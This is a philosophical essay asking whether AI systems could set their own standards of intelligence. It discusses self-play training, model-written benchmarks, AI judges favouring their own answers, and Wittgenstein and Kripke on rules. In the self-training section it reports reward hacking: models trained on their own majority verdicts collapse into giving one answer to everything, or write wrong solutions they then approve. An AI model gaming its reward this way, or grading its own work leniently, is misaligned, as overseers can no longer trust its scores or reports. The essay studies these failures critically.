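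Bratton's examples of AI already at work included Siri, Amazon's recommendations, smart vehicles and industrial robots. In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, Carrico replies that Bratton rescues a failed project "simply by declaring victory". If Siri isn't intelligent by the old standard, calling it an alien intelligence doesn't make it more intelligent. An abacus is also very unlike a person, and nobody takes that as a sign of an alien mind. Carrico also worries that talk of alien minds excuses people. He blames the 2008 financial crash on the bankers who used the trading programs, and thinks that treating the programs as inscrutable agents helps the bankers escape responsibility.

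Carrico's first objection succeeds against Bratton's examples, because Bratton gives a reason to distrust the old test but proposes no new one that Siri could fail. Carrico's description of AI as a series of failures has held up much less well. His second objection is about responsibility, which is a separate question from intelligence, since a court can accept that a dog is intelligent and still fine its owner when it bites someone.

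Even if Bratton is right, it doesn't follow that machines set any criteria. A realist could agree that likeness to humans is the wrong criterion and say that the overlooked systems are intelligent by a measure that doesn't depend on any judge. Supporters of the fourth view must also give a reason to think that machines could supply a criterion themselves.

### Negarestani on intelligence that revises its own concept

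The philosopher Reza Negarestani, who trained as an engineer, offers such a reason in his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). *Reengineering Philosophy*, a conversation between Negarestani and his editor, Mackay, sorts the subject into three levels. The lowest level is intelligent behaviours, such as finding a way through a maze, which are common in nature. The second is mind, which gives the world a structure. Someone with a mind who judges that a thing is blue also grasps that it is coloured and is not red. The third is intelligence in Negarestani's sense, which works out what to think and do with a mind, including changing it.

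Negarestani doesn't think that adding more learning algorithms is enough to produce intelligence. The algorithms would have to work together in a way that lets the system appraise its own standards and revise them. For example, one student might learn to write essays that get high marks, while another asks what essays are for, decides that the marking scheme rewards the wrong things and argues for a better one. The second student is closer to what Negarestani means by intelligence, though the first has a useful ability.

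Negarestani therefore dislikes tests that take present human experience as the benchmark. One well-known proposal is that a machine should be able to make a good cup of coffee, and he asks why an artificial general intelligence would want to make coffee that tastes good to us. In an essay for e-flux, he instead suggests what he calls a philosophical test, which an intelligence passes only if it conceives of bringing about something better than itself and strives to do so.

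Whether a new generation is better depends on the standard used to judge it. Suppose the compressors breed new members that write ever shorter programs. Each generation is better by the group's rule, but the group hasn't revised that rule, because it has never evaluated whether short programs matter. If a new generation is better only by a rule of its own, the test is too easy to pass, because any successor could adopt a rule that favours itself.

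Negarestani seems to think that a new standard needs reasons behind it. In a note to the same essay, he imagines a corrupt builders' guild that makes everyone use materials only its members can get. The guild can enforce this rule, but anyone who knows what keeps a house standing can criticise the rule. A group of machines that adopted a self-serving rule would be open to the same sort of criticism.

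In *An Outside View of Ourselves as a Toy Model AGI*, Negarestani argues that an artificial general intelligence should mirror humans in some ways and diverge from them in others. It should diverge from whatever is local to us, such as our senses, biology and particular languages, but share the abilities that make self-revision possible, including weighing values, acting on purpose, negotiating and even plotting. Sharing these abilities would limit how far its standards could drift from ours. Negarestani also warns that people who try to imagine a wholly inhuman intelligence are especially likely to build in human quirks, because they have stopped looking for them.

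Negarestani also rejects the popular picture of a superintelligence that is radically unlike us. As *Spirit in the Crypt* (Le, 2019), a long review of the book, explains, stories about such a being usually give it goals, values and plans to improve itself. Negarestani thinks that these require self-knowledge, which in turn requires a community with a shared language. Le sides with the philosopher Nick Land, whom he takes to be the book's unnamed target. Land expects machines to exceed our comprehension altogether.

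*Geist and Ge-Stell* (Bensusan, 2020) argues that Negarestani's view commits him to a convergence of norms, and that this conflicts with how reasoning works. People who reason carefully with each other sometimes end up disagreeing more than when they began. If the same could happen between machines and people, a lasting divergence would be possible even if each side understood the other's reasons. This version of the fourth view seems more promising than Land's, because it doesn't require us to call something a standard of intelligence when we can make no sense of it.

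### The shared argument

None of the three writers gives the whole argument, but their claims fit together:

1. People learned the word "intelligent" from human examples and use it for human purposes.
2. Present criteria therefore probably include some features that are typical of humans but that intelligence does not require.
3. An intelligent being can examine the criteria it uses and change them for reasons.
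4. Nothing about this ability depends on human biology, so machines could have it.
5. Machines that had it could discuss and correct one another's judgements without human help.
6. Their bodies, experience and purposes would differ from ours, and so would some of their reasons.
7. So machines could come to hold criteria of intelligence that no human prescribed and that most humans would reject.

Bratton supplies the first two premises, Negarestani the next two and Turing the fifth. Negarestani would want to qualify the sixth. He could accept that machines would start from different places, but he expects good reasons to hold for anyone who can follow them.

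The second premise is plausible, because criteria drawn from human examples have misled people, as they misled Hofstadter about chess. The fourth is more controversial. Negarestani (2022), in *The Inhuman*, holds that rational agency has "no biological essence", but someone who thinks reasons can matter only to a living creature will disagree. They might say that a program can change its criteria, as a river can change its course, but cannot have a reason to.

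The conclusion is only that machines could hold criteria of their own. It leaves open whether those criteria would be any good, and even whether they would be genuine standards. Wittgenstein's doubts about private rules are relevant to the second question. The conclusion could be true even though no machine holds such criteria today, but the fourth premise would be easier to believe if existing systems already did part of what that requires.

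### Four steps in setting a standard

A village baking competition requires four decisions. Someone chooses what everyone will bake, such as a sponge cake. Someone decides what the marks will depend on, such as flavour and texture but not decoration. Someone tastes each cake and gives it a mark. Someone also decides what a high mark means, for example that the baker is skilled and doesn't just have a good oven.

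Setting standards for machines involves the same steps: choosing the tasks, scoring the answers, choosing the scoring rule and deciding what the score means. A system can take over one step without taking over the others. Computers have scored answers for decades, and nobody thinks a machine that marks multiple-choice exams sets the standard for the pupils. The last two steps matter most to the fourth view, because a criterion of intelligence is a decision about what a good score has to show.

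### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model on exercises that it wrote for itself. They did so partly because the usual material for training models to reason, large collections of problems gathered by experts, is expensive. They also suggest that if AI ever surpasses human intelligence, it may have little to learn from tasks that people can write.

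The same model plays two roles. As the *proposer*, it writes a short computer program and an input for it. A code executor, software that runs programs written in the language Python, then works out the correct output. As the *solver*, the model sees part of this and has to supply the rest. Take a program that reverses a list and deletes the first item, with the input 1, 2, 3. The output is 2, 1. The exercise can take three forms:

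- Deduction: the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- Abduction: it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- Induction: it sees some inputs and outputs, with a short description, and writes a program that also works on hidden examples.

The third form includes a description because infinitely many programs fit any small set of examples, just as more than one formula continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8.

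The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds over several attempts at the same task. If *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, the reward is:

r = 0 if *s* = 0 or *s* = 1, and r = 1 − *s* otherwise

The proposer receives no reward for a task that the solver always or never gets right. It receives a reward of 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two out of eight attempts, and 0.25 if the solver succeeds in six. Wrong or badly formatted responses also incur penalties.

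Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the proposer the most, which is roughly true on average. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver manages at least once, but the reward is zero if the solver fails every attempt, which is more likely on very hard tasks. If the solver's true chance of success on each attempt is *p* and it makes *n* attempts, the proposer's expected reward is (1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With eight attempts, this is about 0.29 when *p* is 5%, 0.65 when it is 25% and 0.50 when it is 50%. The proposer therefore does best with tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

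The method raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model for writing code, from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics benchmarks. The mathematics gain is more impressive because all the exercises were about code. The model's overall average of 50.4 beat the 48.6 scored by the best comparable model, which had trained on 57,000 curated problems. The method did less well with Llama-3.1-8B, adding 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 for a rival method that used human-curated problems.

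The model set part of the standard by choosing the exercises, which is a real change from earlier methods. It also fixed the right answer to each one by writing a program, but Python determined what made an answer right. People chose the three forms of exercise, banned certain software packages, required every program to give the same output each time it ran, and wrote the formula for the reward. "Zero" refers only to the problems in this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text.

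People also decided what the reward was meant to measure. Zhao and colleagues wanted to reward tasks that would improve the model, but the formula measures only how often the model fails them. The solver may fail three times in four on a program that multiplies long numbers in a tedious way, yet learn very little from it. A system that noticed this and replaced the formula with one that measured improvement directly would have begun to choose its own scoring rule. Absolute Zero could not do this. Zhao and colleagues also used benchmarks designed by people, including competition mathematics, to test whether the training had worked.

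### Automated capability discovery

In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model, the "scientist", invent tests for another, the "subject", which may be a copy of the same model. They aimed to find abilities and weaknesses that the people who write benchmarks would not have thought to look for.

The scientist sees a sample of earlier tests, then proposes a new family of tasks, names the ability they are meant to measure, and writes the instructions and the scoring code. The code checks answers to tasks that have a single right answer, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judges the rest, such as creative writing. The scientist keeps a proposal only if it considers the tasks "interestingly new" compared with the most similar earlier tests. The subject then attempts the tasks several times. The system records a capability if the subject consistently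 succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

Lu and colleagues ran this loop 5,000 times with GPT-4o in both roles, at about ten cents per task. The runs produced 1,330 tasks that passed the filter, from logic puzzles to legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous riddle with 17 clues, but failed at some things that most people would find easy. For example, when asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it didn't replace "dog".

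To check the results, Lu and colleagues showed tasks and answers to human raters, who judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The raters' scores agreed with the automatic scorer's at an F1 of 0.86, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the raters and the scorer each passed 100 answers and 86 of them were the same, F1 would be 0.86. The automatic scorer was slightly too generous. Raters and scorer agreed least about the tasks that raters considered very difficult, which are the ones where people would most like a machine's help. It is hard to know which of them was wrong on those tasks.

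One of the successes that Lu and colleagues single out shows how an error could get through. The task gave three views of a solid object. Taken literally, the views don't fit together, because the front view was 7 units tall (a square 4 units high with a 3-unit triangle on top) and the side view was only 5. GPT-4o answered that the object was a square pyramid with a height of 3 units and a total height of 5, but a pyramid seen from the front is a triangle with no square under it. The question seems faulty and the answer doubtful, yet Lu and colleagues present the example as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

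The scientist model does more than Absolute Zero's proposer because it writes scoring rules as well as tasks. It also begins the fourth step by naming the ability that each task measures, and the system compiles its findings into a report. "Interestingly new" is especially close to a self-set criterion because people asked for interesting tasks but left the model to judge what was interesting. But the model learned what people find interesting from human writing, so its judgement may only reproduce ours. "Interestingly new" is also a criterion for good questions rather than for intelligence.

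People designed the rest of the scheme, including the rule that consistent success counts as a capability, and they decided whether to trust it. When the automatic scorer and the human raters disagreed, Lu and colleagues counted the disagreement against the scorer. That is a natural choice in a first experiment, but human judgement was still the standard for judging the machine's scoring.

### Anthropic's index

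In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an index of how far AI has taken over the company's AI research. Anthropic acknowledged that its own models rated the work. By their ratings, the share that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic specified that humans still supervised the work in this category.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had explained in June why the company wanted evidence of this kind. Public benchmarks can show what a model can do, it said, but only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much the model speeds up AI development. Outsiders cannot easily check such evidence. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

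Asking people has not worked very well either. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report and thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR added that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Models can rate far more work than a few employees can, and can apply the same instructions every time.

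They may also be biased, since models tend to prefer their own answers and these models were rating Claude's share of the credit. A constant bias would have inflated both figures, so it can't easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26%. A change of rater between February and August, or a change in how employees described their work, might explain some of the rise, so the direction of the trend is more credible than the exact figure.

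The index hands over only one of the four steps to a machine. Anthropic decided to measure leadership and to treat the result as a sign of how fast AI is developing. If it had instead counted ideas that turned out to be right, the figure might have been much lower or higher. Leading a quarter of the research may also be evidence that Claude is intelligent, but nobody has to accept it as the criterion for intelligence.

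### Which steps machines now take

| Step | Absolute Zero | Automated capability discovery | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | The model, within three forms set by people | The model | People chose to rate the company's own research |
| Scoring answers | Python | Code written by the model, or GPT-4o | Anthropic's models |
| Choosing the scoring rule | People | The model for each task, people for the overall scheme | People |
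| Deciding what the score means | People | The model names the ability, people decide whether to trust the result | People |

Machines now choose tasks and score answers, sometimes with little help. They can also write a scoring rule for a particular task when people have told them what the rule is for. People still decide what the testing is meant to show, and in none of these cases did a machine adopt a criterion of intelligence. The compressors, an invented example, have taken all four steps, since they chose their rule and use the ratings to decide who gets the difficult work.

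These systems give the fourth premise some support because they show that a program can write a sensible test, and even one that surprises its designers. A few years ago someone might have doubted this. But writing a test for an ability that people already care about is different from deciding that they care about the wrong ability, as Negarestani's second student does. None of these experiments required a model to make that decision.

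People could also keep the last step in name only. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic thinks it is on a path where humans keep control of the direction of research, but that human review of code has already become the bottleneck. The obvious way to remove it is to let models do more of the reviewing. A headteacher who signs every school report still officially decides what the marks mean. But if she no longer has time to read the pupils' work, she has to take the marks largely on trust, and she may not notice when they begin to measure something else.

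## Whether a standard that a system sets for itself is a standard

Everything satisfies some criterion, so the fact that a system satisfies its own seems to show nothing about it. This is the triviality objection. If a thermostat displayed the message "Intelligence means keeping a room at 20 degrees" and kept its room at 20 degrees, it would be intelligent by the criterion on its display. A stone is intelligent by the criterion of staying where someone puts it. The objection applies to a group of clever machines as much as to a thermostat.

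The objection shows that meeting one's own criterion is not enough for intelligence, but not that the criterion is empty, since a thermostat with a broken heater would fail to meet it. But suppose the thermostat's thermometer sticks at 20 while the room cools to 12. The thermostat fails if its criterion concerns the temperature of the room, but if the criterion is only that its own reading should be 20, it passes however cold the room gets.

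Keeping a room at 20 degrees is a standard, though not one for intelligence. A stuck temperature reading isn't a standard for anything, and Wittgenstein's remarks about private rules help to explain why.

### The diary

In section 258 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines someone who keeps a diary about a sensation. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* (2014) retells the story with a castaway on a desert island. Whenever he has the sensation, he concentrates on it and writes "S". He has no definition of "S" in words, and he relies on this inward pointing to give the sign its meaning. The argument that he fails goes roughly like this:

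1. A sign has a meaning only if some uses of it would be correct and others incorrect.
2. When the castaway writes "S", all he has to go by is his impression that this is the same sensation as before.
3. If that impression were mistaken, nothing could reveal the mistake.
4. So there is no difference between his being right and his seeming to himself to be right.
5. So no use of "S" is correct or incorrect, and it has no meaning.

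*Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes Wittgenstein's own words for the fourth step: "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".

The first premise is hard to deny, but *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* points out that the diary passage supports a slightly different claim from the one the argument needs. The fourth step may confuse having no way to check with having nothing to check. Nobody can now count the hairs on Julius Caesar's head, yet a guess about their number is right or wrong. A defender can reply that we already know what counts as a hair, whereas the castaway's inward pointing was supposed to settle what counts as the same sensation. If he only feels that he has settled it, there may be no fact for later uses of "S" to match.

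Even if Wittgenstein's private language argument works, it applies only to a language that nobody else could understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* explains that he did not mean to rule out a diary in a personal code, because someone else could in principle decipher it. Engineers can record, copy and replay a program's internal states. If a program writes "S" whenever a certain pattern of activity occurs in it, an engineer can compare Monday's pattern with Tuesday's. The argument therefore doesn't rule out a machine having its own standard, even one that no human has yet worked out.

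Recording the states doesn't give the machine a standard either. If Tuesday's pattern differs from Monday's in three of a thousand values, the engineer can't tell from the recording whether the program has misused "S" or whether "S" covers both patterns. The recording shows what the program did but not what it should have done. The engineer would have the same problem if the program had written "intelligent" instead of "S".

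### Kripke's community

Saul Kripke made this difficulty central in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language* (1984), Wright says that Kripke treats the diary argument as a direct consequence of a more general problem about following rules.

PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* outlines his best-known example, which concerns addition. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. On that rule she should have said 5. All her past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what makes 125 the right answer.

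Using a program's code to settle which rule it follows is like saying that a person means whatever rule she is disposed to follow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* lists three problems with this view of people, and all of them seem to affect programs too. Dispositions are finite, as a program's memory is, but addition covers numbers of any size. People make systematic errors, just as programs have bugs. And a disposition determines what someone will answer, not what she ought to answer. We usually identify a bug by comparing the code with what the programmer wanted, but we can't use the programmer's wishes this way if the program has set its own criterion.

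Kripke asks when we are entitled to say that someone is adding, instead of looking for a fact about the woman alone. We say it of a child when her answers agree with ours often enough and she accepts correction when they don't. *A Sceptical Guide to Meaning and Rules* (2006) defends this approach and argues that the conditions we actually use rule out private rule-following. Most early commentators denied that this was Wittgenstein's view. Kloeg argues in *Community Rules* (2013) that we can accept the lesson of the diary and still hold that an individual can follow rules alone. If so, a single machine might have a standard, whereas on Kripke's view it would need others whose answers could agree with its own and who could correct it.

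Kripke's conditions require a community, which need not be human, and the compressors, with their rule about short programs, seem to form one. Any member can run another's program and reject it if the output is wrong, and a member that claims a better rating than it deserves can lose it.

If the members of a community are all copies of one program, they will give the same verdicts and make the same errors. Checking one copy against another would be like Wittgenstein's example of a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Members can correct one another only if they are able to disagree, so five programs with different training might make a better community than a million copies of one.

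Even a varied group of machines could drift together. If every member began to count bits in the same new way, none would object, and outsiders could say only that the group had changed how it counted. On Kripke's view, human communities are in the same position, so his view gives no reason to think that human standards are real and machine standards are not.

### Recognition

The members can correct one another only if they treat one another as answerable for what they say. Brandom (1999), in *Some Pragmatist Themes in Hegel's Idealism*, traces this idea to Kant, who held that a judgement differs from a response because whoever makes it is responsible for it. A parrot that squawks "red" at a tomato isn't committed to anything, but a person who judges that the tomato is red has bound herself by a rule about what counts as red and can be wrong by that rule.

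But if I can release myself from a promise whenever I like, I haven't promised anything. As with the castaway, nothing holds me to what I have laid down. In his Vienna lectures, *Recollection and Recognition* (2019), Brandom reads Hegel as answering that other people have to hold me to it, because people institute norms by recognising one another. A violinist, for example, can choose whose opinion of her playing she respects, but she can't choose what their opinion will be.

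On this view, being a thinker is partly a status, like being a club's treasurer, except that only thinkers can confer it, and those who receive it must confer it in return. This doesn't imply that thinkers can confer it on anything they like. Brandom argues in *Heroism and Magnanimity* that people's attitudes have authority over such statuses, but that this authority is limited and brings responsibilities.

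The others who hold a system to a standard may not have to be human. Brandom (2015), in *From Subordination, through Autonomy, to Mutual Recognition*, describes selves as subjects that can undertake responsibilities and exercise authority, a description that doesn't mention biology. It is harder to tell whether machines do these things. When a compressor submits a faulty program, the others lower its rating and give it easier work, and it tries again. This is a little like holding it to a commitment, but a technician can recalibrate a thermostat without holding it to anything. To be held to a commitment, the compressor would also have to treat its submission as a claim that it owes the others reasons for, and demand reasons from them.

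Lewis, in *Hegel and the ethics of Brandom's metaphysics*, objects that Brandom has not acknowledged the ethical dimension of Hegel's view, in which people settle norms within "ethical life", the shared customs and institutions of a society. If Lewis is right about what recognition requires, a group that only exchanges ratings probably shares too few customs and institutions to qualify, though its members would still not have to be human.

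Recognition also doesn't guarantee quality, whoever gives it. Members of a poetry circle can sincerely admire one another's poems, hold one another to the circle's rules and still write badly. Their recognition may give them good standing in the circle without making the poems good. Machines that recognised only one another would be open to the same suspicion, and existing models already show how it might arise.

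### Models that judge their own answers

Developers often ask one language model to mark another's answers, because human marking is slow and expensive. Sometimes the judge and the author are the same model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 by having each model summarise news articles, then choose the better of two summaries without being told who wrote them. The models disproportionately chose their own. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, and further training that made models better at recognising their own work strengthened the preference.

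When the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries in the same experiments, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. Llama 2's choices depended so heavily on order that it was hardly applying a standard for summaries at all.

Later work questioned whether models preferred their own answers because they had written them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that models used as judges gave higher ratings to text they could predict more easily, whoever had written it. A model's own text tends to be easy for it to predict, so a preference for predictable text can look like a preference for its own work.

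A model may also prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used problems with checkable answers to separate deserved preference from undeserved. They looked at mathematics problems where just one of two answers was correct. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's own answer was seldom wrong.

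The 86% should be compared with a control, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be bad at marking any answer to it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favoured that answer just as often, authorship didn't explain its mistake. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. When they reran the 2024 summarising experiment, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than it favoured other models' inferior ones. That reversal is based on fewer than 200 of GPT-4's summaries, and another model judged which were inferior. But Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong answers on the mathematics problems by 20 percentage points.

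Models can favour their own work even when the criteria are precise. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether programs passed particular tests, which a computer could check by running them. Eight models were significantly more likely to wrongly pass their own failing programs than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to do so, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. When judging its own programs, it may have repeated the mistakes it made in writing them. In a separate trial on following instructions, a majority vote among five models from different families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it, as one would expect if those families share some of their errors.

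The newest of these studies uses medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the names hidden. Since every judge ranked the same answers, the researchers could compare the place a model gave its own answer with the average place that the other seven gave it. On average, models put their own answers 1.22 places higher. Four of the eight show how much they varied:

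| Judge | Average place of its answers, all judges | Places by which it favoured its own | Rival answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.52 | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 0.32 | 18.8% |

The bias is clear but limited. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked more than four-fifths of its rivals' answers above its own, so a model can do badly by its own judgement. Revealing the names slightly reduced the bias, which suggests that the models were responding to a style or a way of reasoning more than to a name. Doctors had not finished checking the answers, so the figures measure how far each judge departs from the other models, not from good medicine. GPT-5.6 Sol could be right about its own answers and the other seven models wrong, though nothing in the study suggests this.

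### When a model trains on its own verdicts

A biased judge does more damage when it is trained on its own verdicts. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model without correct answers. The model attempted each problem 32 times, and the training program treated the most common answer as correct. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 if it didn't.

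Suppose 20 attempts give the answer 12 and the other 12 give 15. The average reward is 20/32, or about 0.63. If the true answer is 12, training pushes the model in the right direction. Common answers are correct more often than rare ones. But if all 32 attempts give 7, the average reward is 1 regardless of the question.

At first the method worked well. Accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained with the correct answers, and at its peak was roughly double the original model's. On the largest set, of about 17,000 problems, the peak came after 400 to 600 training steps. Then the reward jumped to its highest level and accuracy collapsed. The model was producing near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

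Other researchers have found the same pattern:

- *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested several ways of rewarding a model from its own confidence. All helped when confidence went with correctness, and all eventually collapsed, however the researchers tuned them.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) had a model answer questions about its own solutions. It learned to write wrong solutions that it would then approve.
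- *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) found that the majority answers became less accurate before performance collapsed. Removing the wrong ones kept training stable, which is good evidence that they were the cause.

Training can avoid collapse when the set of problems is small. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently went wrong with 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that with few problems, the model settles on an answer to each and has little left to learn, whereas with a steady supply of new ones, giving the same answer to every problem becomes the easiest way to earn the reward.

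In one remedy, Shafayat and colleagues had the original model choose its majority answers before training began, then kept those answers fixed. Training stayed stable and did about as well, although many of the answers must have been wrong. In the self-questioning experiment, supplying the correct answers to just 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. Absolute Zero, in which a model wrote its own exercises, had a similar safeguard because the model could not change what Python did.

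People chose the reward in all these experiments, so none of the models set its own criterion. But a machine that did set its own could have the same problem, and its perfect score would give no sign that anything was wrong.

### Four conditions

The arguments and the experiments suggest four conditions that a self-set criterion should meet.

To count as a standard, a criterion that a system sets for itself must be one the system can fail. The thermostat's stuck reading does not meet this condition. Qwen 3.8 27B's ranking of medical answers does, since the model placed its own near the bottom. Failure must also be detectable, not just imaginable.

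**It is fixed before the result.** In the self-training experiment, the "correct" answer changed whenever the model's answers did. Fixing the "correct" answers beforehand stopped this. The condition still allows a system to revise its criterion for good reasons, as Negarestani thinks an intelligence must, but the system can't use the revision to count an earlier failure as a success.

**Others can apply it.** They must be able to reach a verdict without asking the system for its own, even if they dislike the criterion. They should also differ from the system enough to make different mistakes, because otherwise their agreement doesn't independently confirm its verdict. The compressors meet this condition because their human graders can check every rating.

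**It predicts success at something else.** The thermostat with a working thermometer meets the first three conditions: it can fail, someone set its target in advance, and anybody can check the room with their own thermometer. Keeping a room at 20 degrees is therefore a good standard, but it is a poor standard for intelligence because success at it predicts success at almost nothing else. If compressors with short programs also turned out to be better at repairing software or finding new proofs, their rating would have a much stronger claim to be a standard for intelligence.

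One objection is that the fourth condition brings back an outside standard, because somebody has to decide what the "something else" is and what counts as success at it. If people decide, the machines are no longer setting their own criterion. If the machines decide, they can choose whatever their rating already predicts, and the triviality objection applies again. Astrologers could defend a horoscope in the same way, by showing that it predicts what other astrologers will say.

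The machines could choose the other task themselves, so long as their ratings don't determine its outcome. Whether a proof checker accepts a proof or a bridge stands doesn't depend on what the group thinks of the member that produced it. The tasks should also be ones that the group did not use when it settled on its criterion. This does bring in a fact about the world from outside the group, but not a human opinion about intelligence. Psychologists accept the same constraint on IQ tests.

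The reply still leaves room for choice. One group of machines might care about proofs and another about bridges, and their criteria could rank the same two systems in opposite orders, as two reference machines can in Legg and Hutter's measure. Both criteria could meet all four conditions. Each group could then be right by a standard it might have failed, and a human who preferred a third standard would need a stronger objection than that the machines had invented theirs.

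## Whether there could be intelligence that humans cannot recognise

Machines could share a standard of intelligence that only machines can apply. If they met that standard, and perhaps ours too, would anybody find out? Philosophers have argued about a similar question for fifty years, mostly using aliens and children as examples.

### Three claims

People who say that we might fail to recognise an intelligence can mean any of these:

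- There is intelligence that people have not yet recognised, though they could do so with the abilities and methods they already have.
- There could be intelligence that unaided humans cannot recognise. They would need something extra, such as an instrument, the key to a code or records going back centuries.
- There could be intelligence that humans cannot recognise even in principle. Nobody with a human mind could have good grounds for calling it intelligent, however well placed and equipped they were and however long they took.

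People have almost certainly overlooked some intelligence, perhaps including that of flatworms. Noema's *The Space Of Possible Minds* describes humans and today's AIs as two data points on a spectrum of intelligent beings, and calls for expanding our "narrow ability to recognize minds". That advice makes sense only if the ability can grow, so it doesn't support the claim that humans could never recognise some kinds of intelligence, even in principle.

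Recognising an intelligence is also easier than understanding it. A child who loses to a chess grandmaster in twenty moves may not understand any of the moves, but she has strong evidence that her opponent plays well. Professional Go players were in a similar position when the program AlphaGo beat them with moves they would rarely have chosen. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) write in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that people can learn from AlphaGo's play largely because people invented the game. By contrast, someone watching two aliens play an unknown game might not know who was winning, or even that they were playing one.

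### Davidson's argument

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known reason to doubt that a mind could be wholly beyond us. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, attacks the idea that two groups might organise their experience so differently that neither could translate the other's language. His subject is language and thought, not intelligence in general, so the argument doesn't apply to flatworms. If it works, though, it applies to any intelligence that has thoughts and expresses them. It goes roughly like this:

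1. Speaking a language takes a great many detailed beliefs and intentions. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing that it is raining, and intends to.
2. We can't credit a speaker with beliefs as detailed as these unless we can translate her words.
3. We can't begin to translate her words unless we assume that she is right about most things, by our own lights.
4. So if we have grounds for calling something a language, we can interpret much of it, and we will find that its speakers broadly agree with us.
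5. So we could never have grounds for judging that someone's beliefs or concepts were radically different from ours.

Davidson supports the assumption of agreement with an example. A ketch and a yawl both have two masts but differ in where the rear one stands. If a ketch sails past and your companion says "Look at that handsome yawl", he may have misseen it. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses the word "yawl" differently from you. You work this out by assuming that he sees roughly what you see. With a stranger, you know only which sentences she accepts and when, so you have to start by assuming that most of them are true. Davidson calls this charity and says that it "is not an option" but a condition of understanding anyone.

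Davidson questions whether we could learn about an untranslatable language indirectly. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and the Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. Davidson objects that we would have to know that the Saturnians were translating. If they told us they were, we should wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian. We could trust them more if they used Plutonian messages to predict storms correctly, but then some Plutonian would be translatable after all. People who ask one AI system what another means have the same problem of knowing whether it is translating.

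There may sometimes be grounds for calling something a language without translating it. Before Michael Ventris deciphered Linear B in 1952, nobody could read the clay tablets found in Crete and mainland Greece, yet scholars correctly recognised the marks on them as writing. They could see repeated signs and numerals, and they knew that people had made the tablets. Davidson could answer that Linear B was translatable all along, and that the scholars relied on what they already knew about people. They would have had much less evidence if the marks had been found on another planet and made by something unknown.

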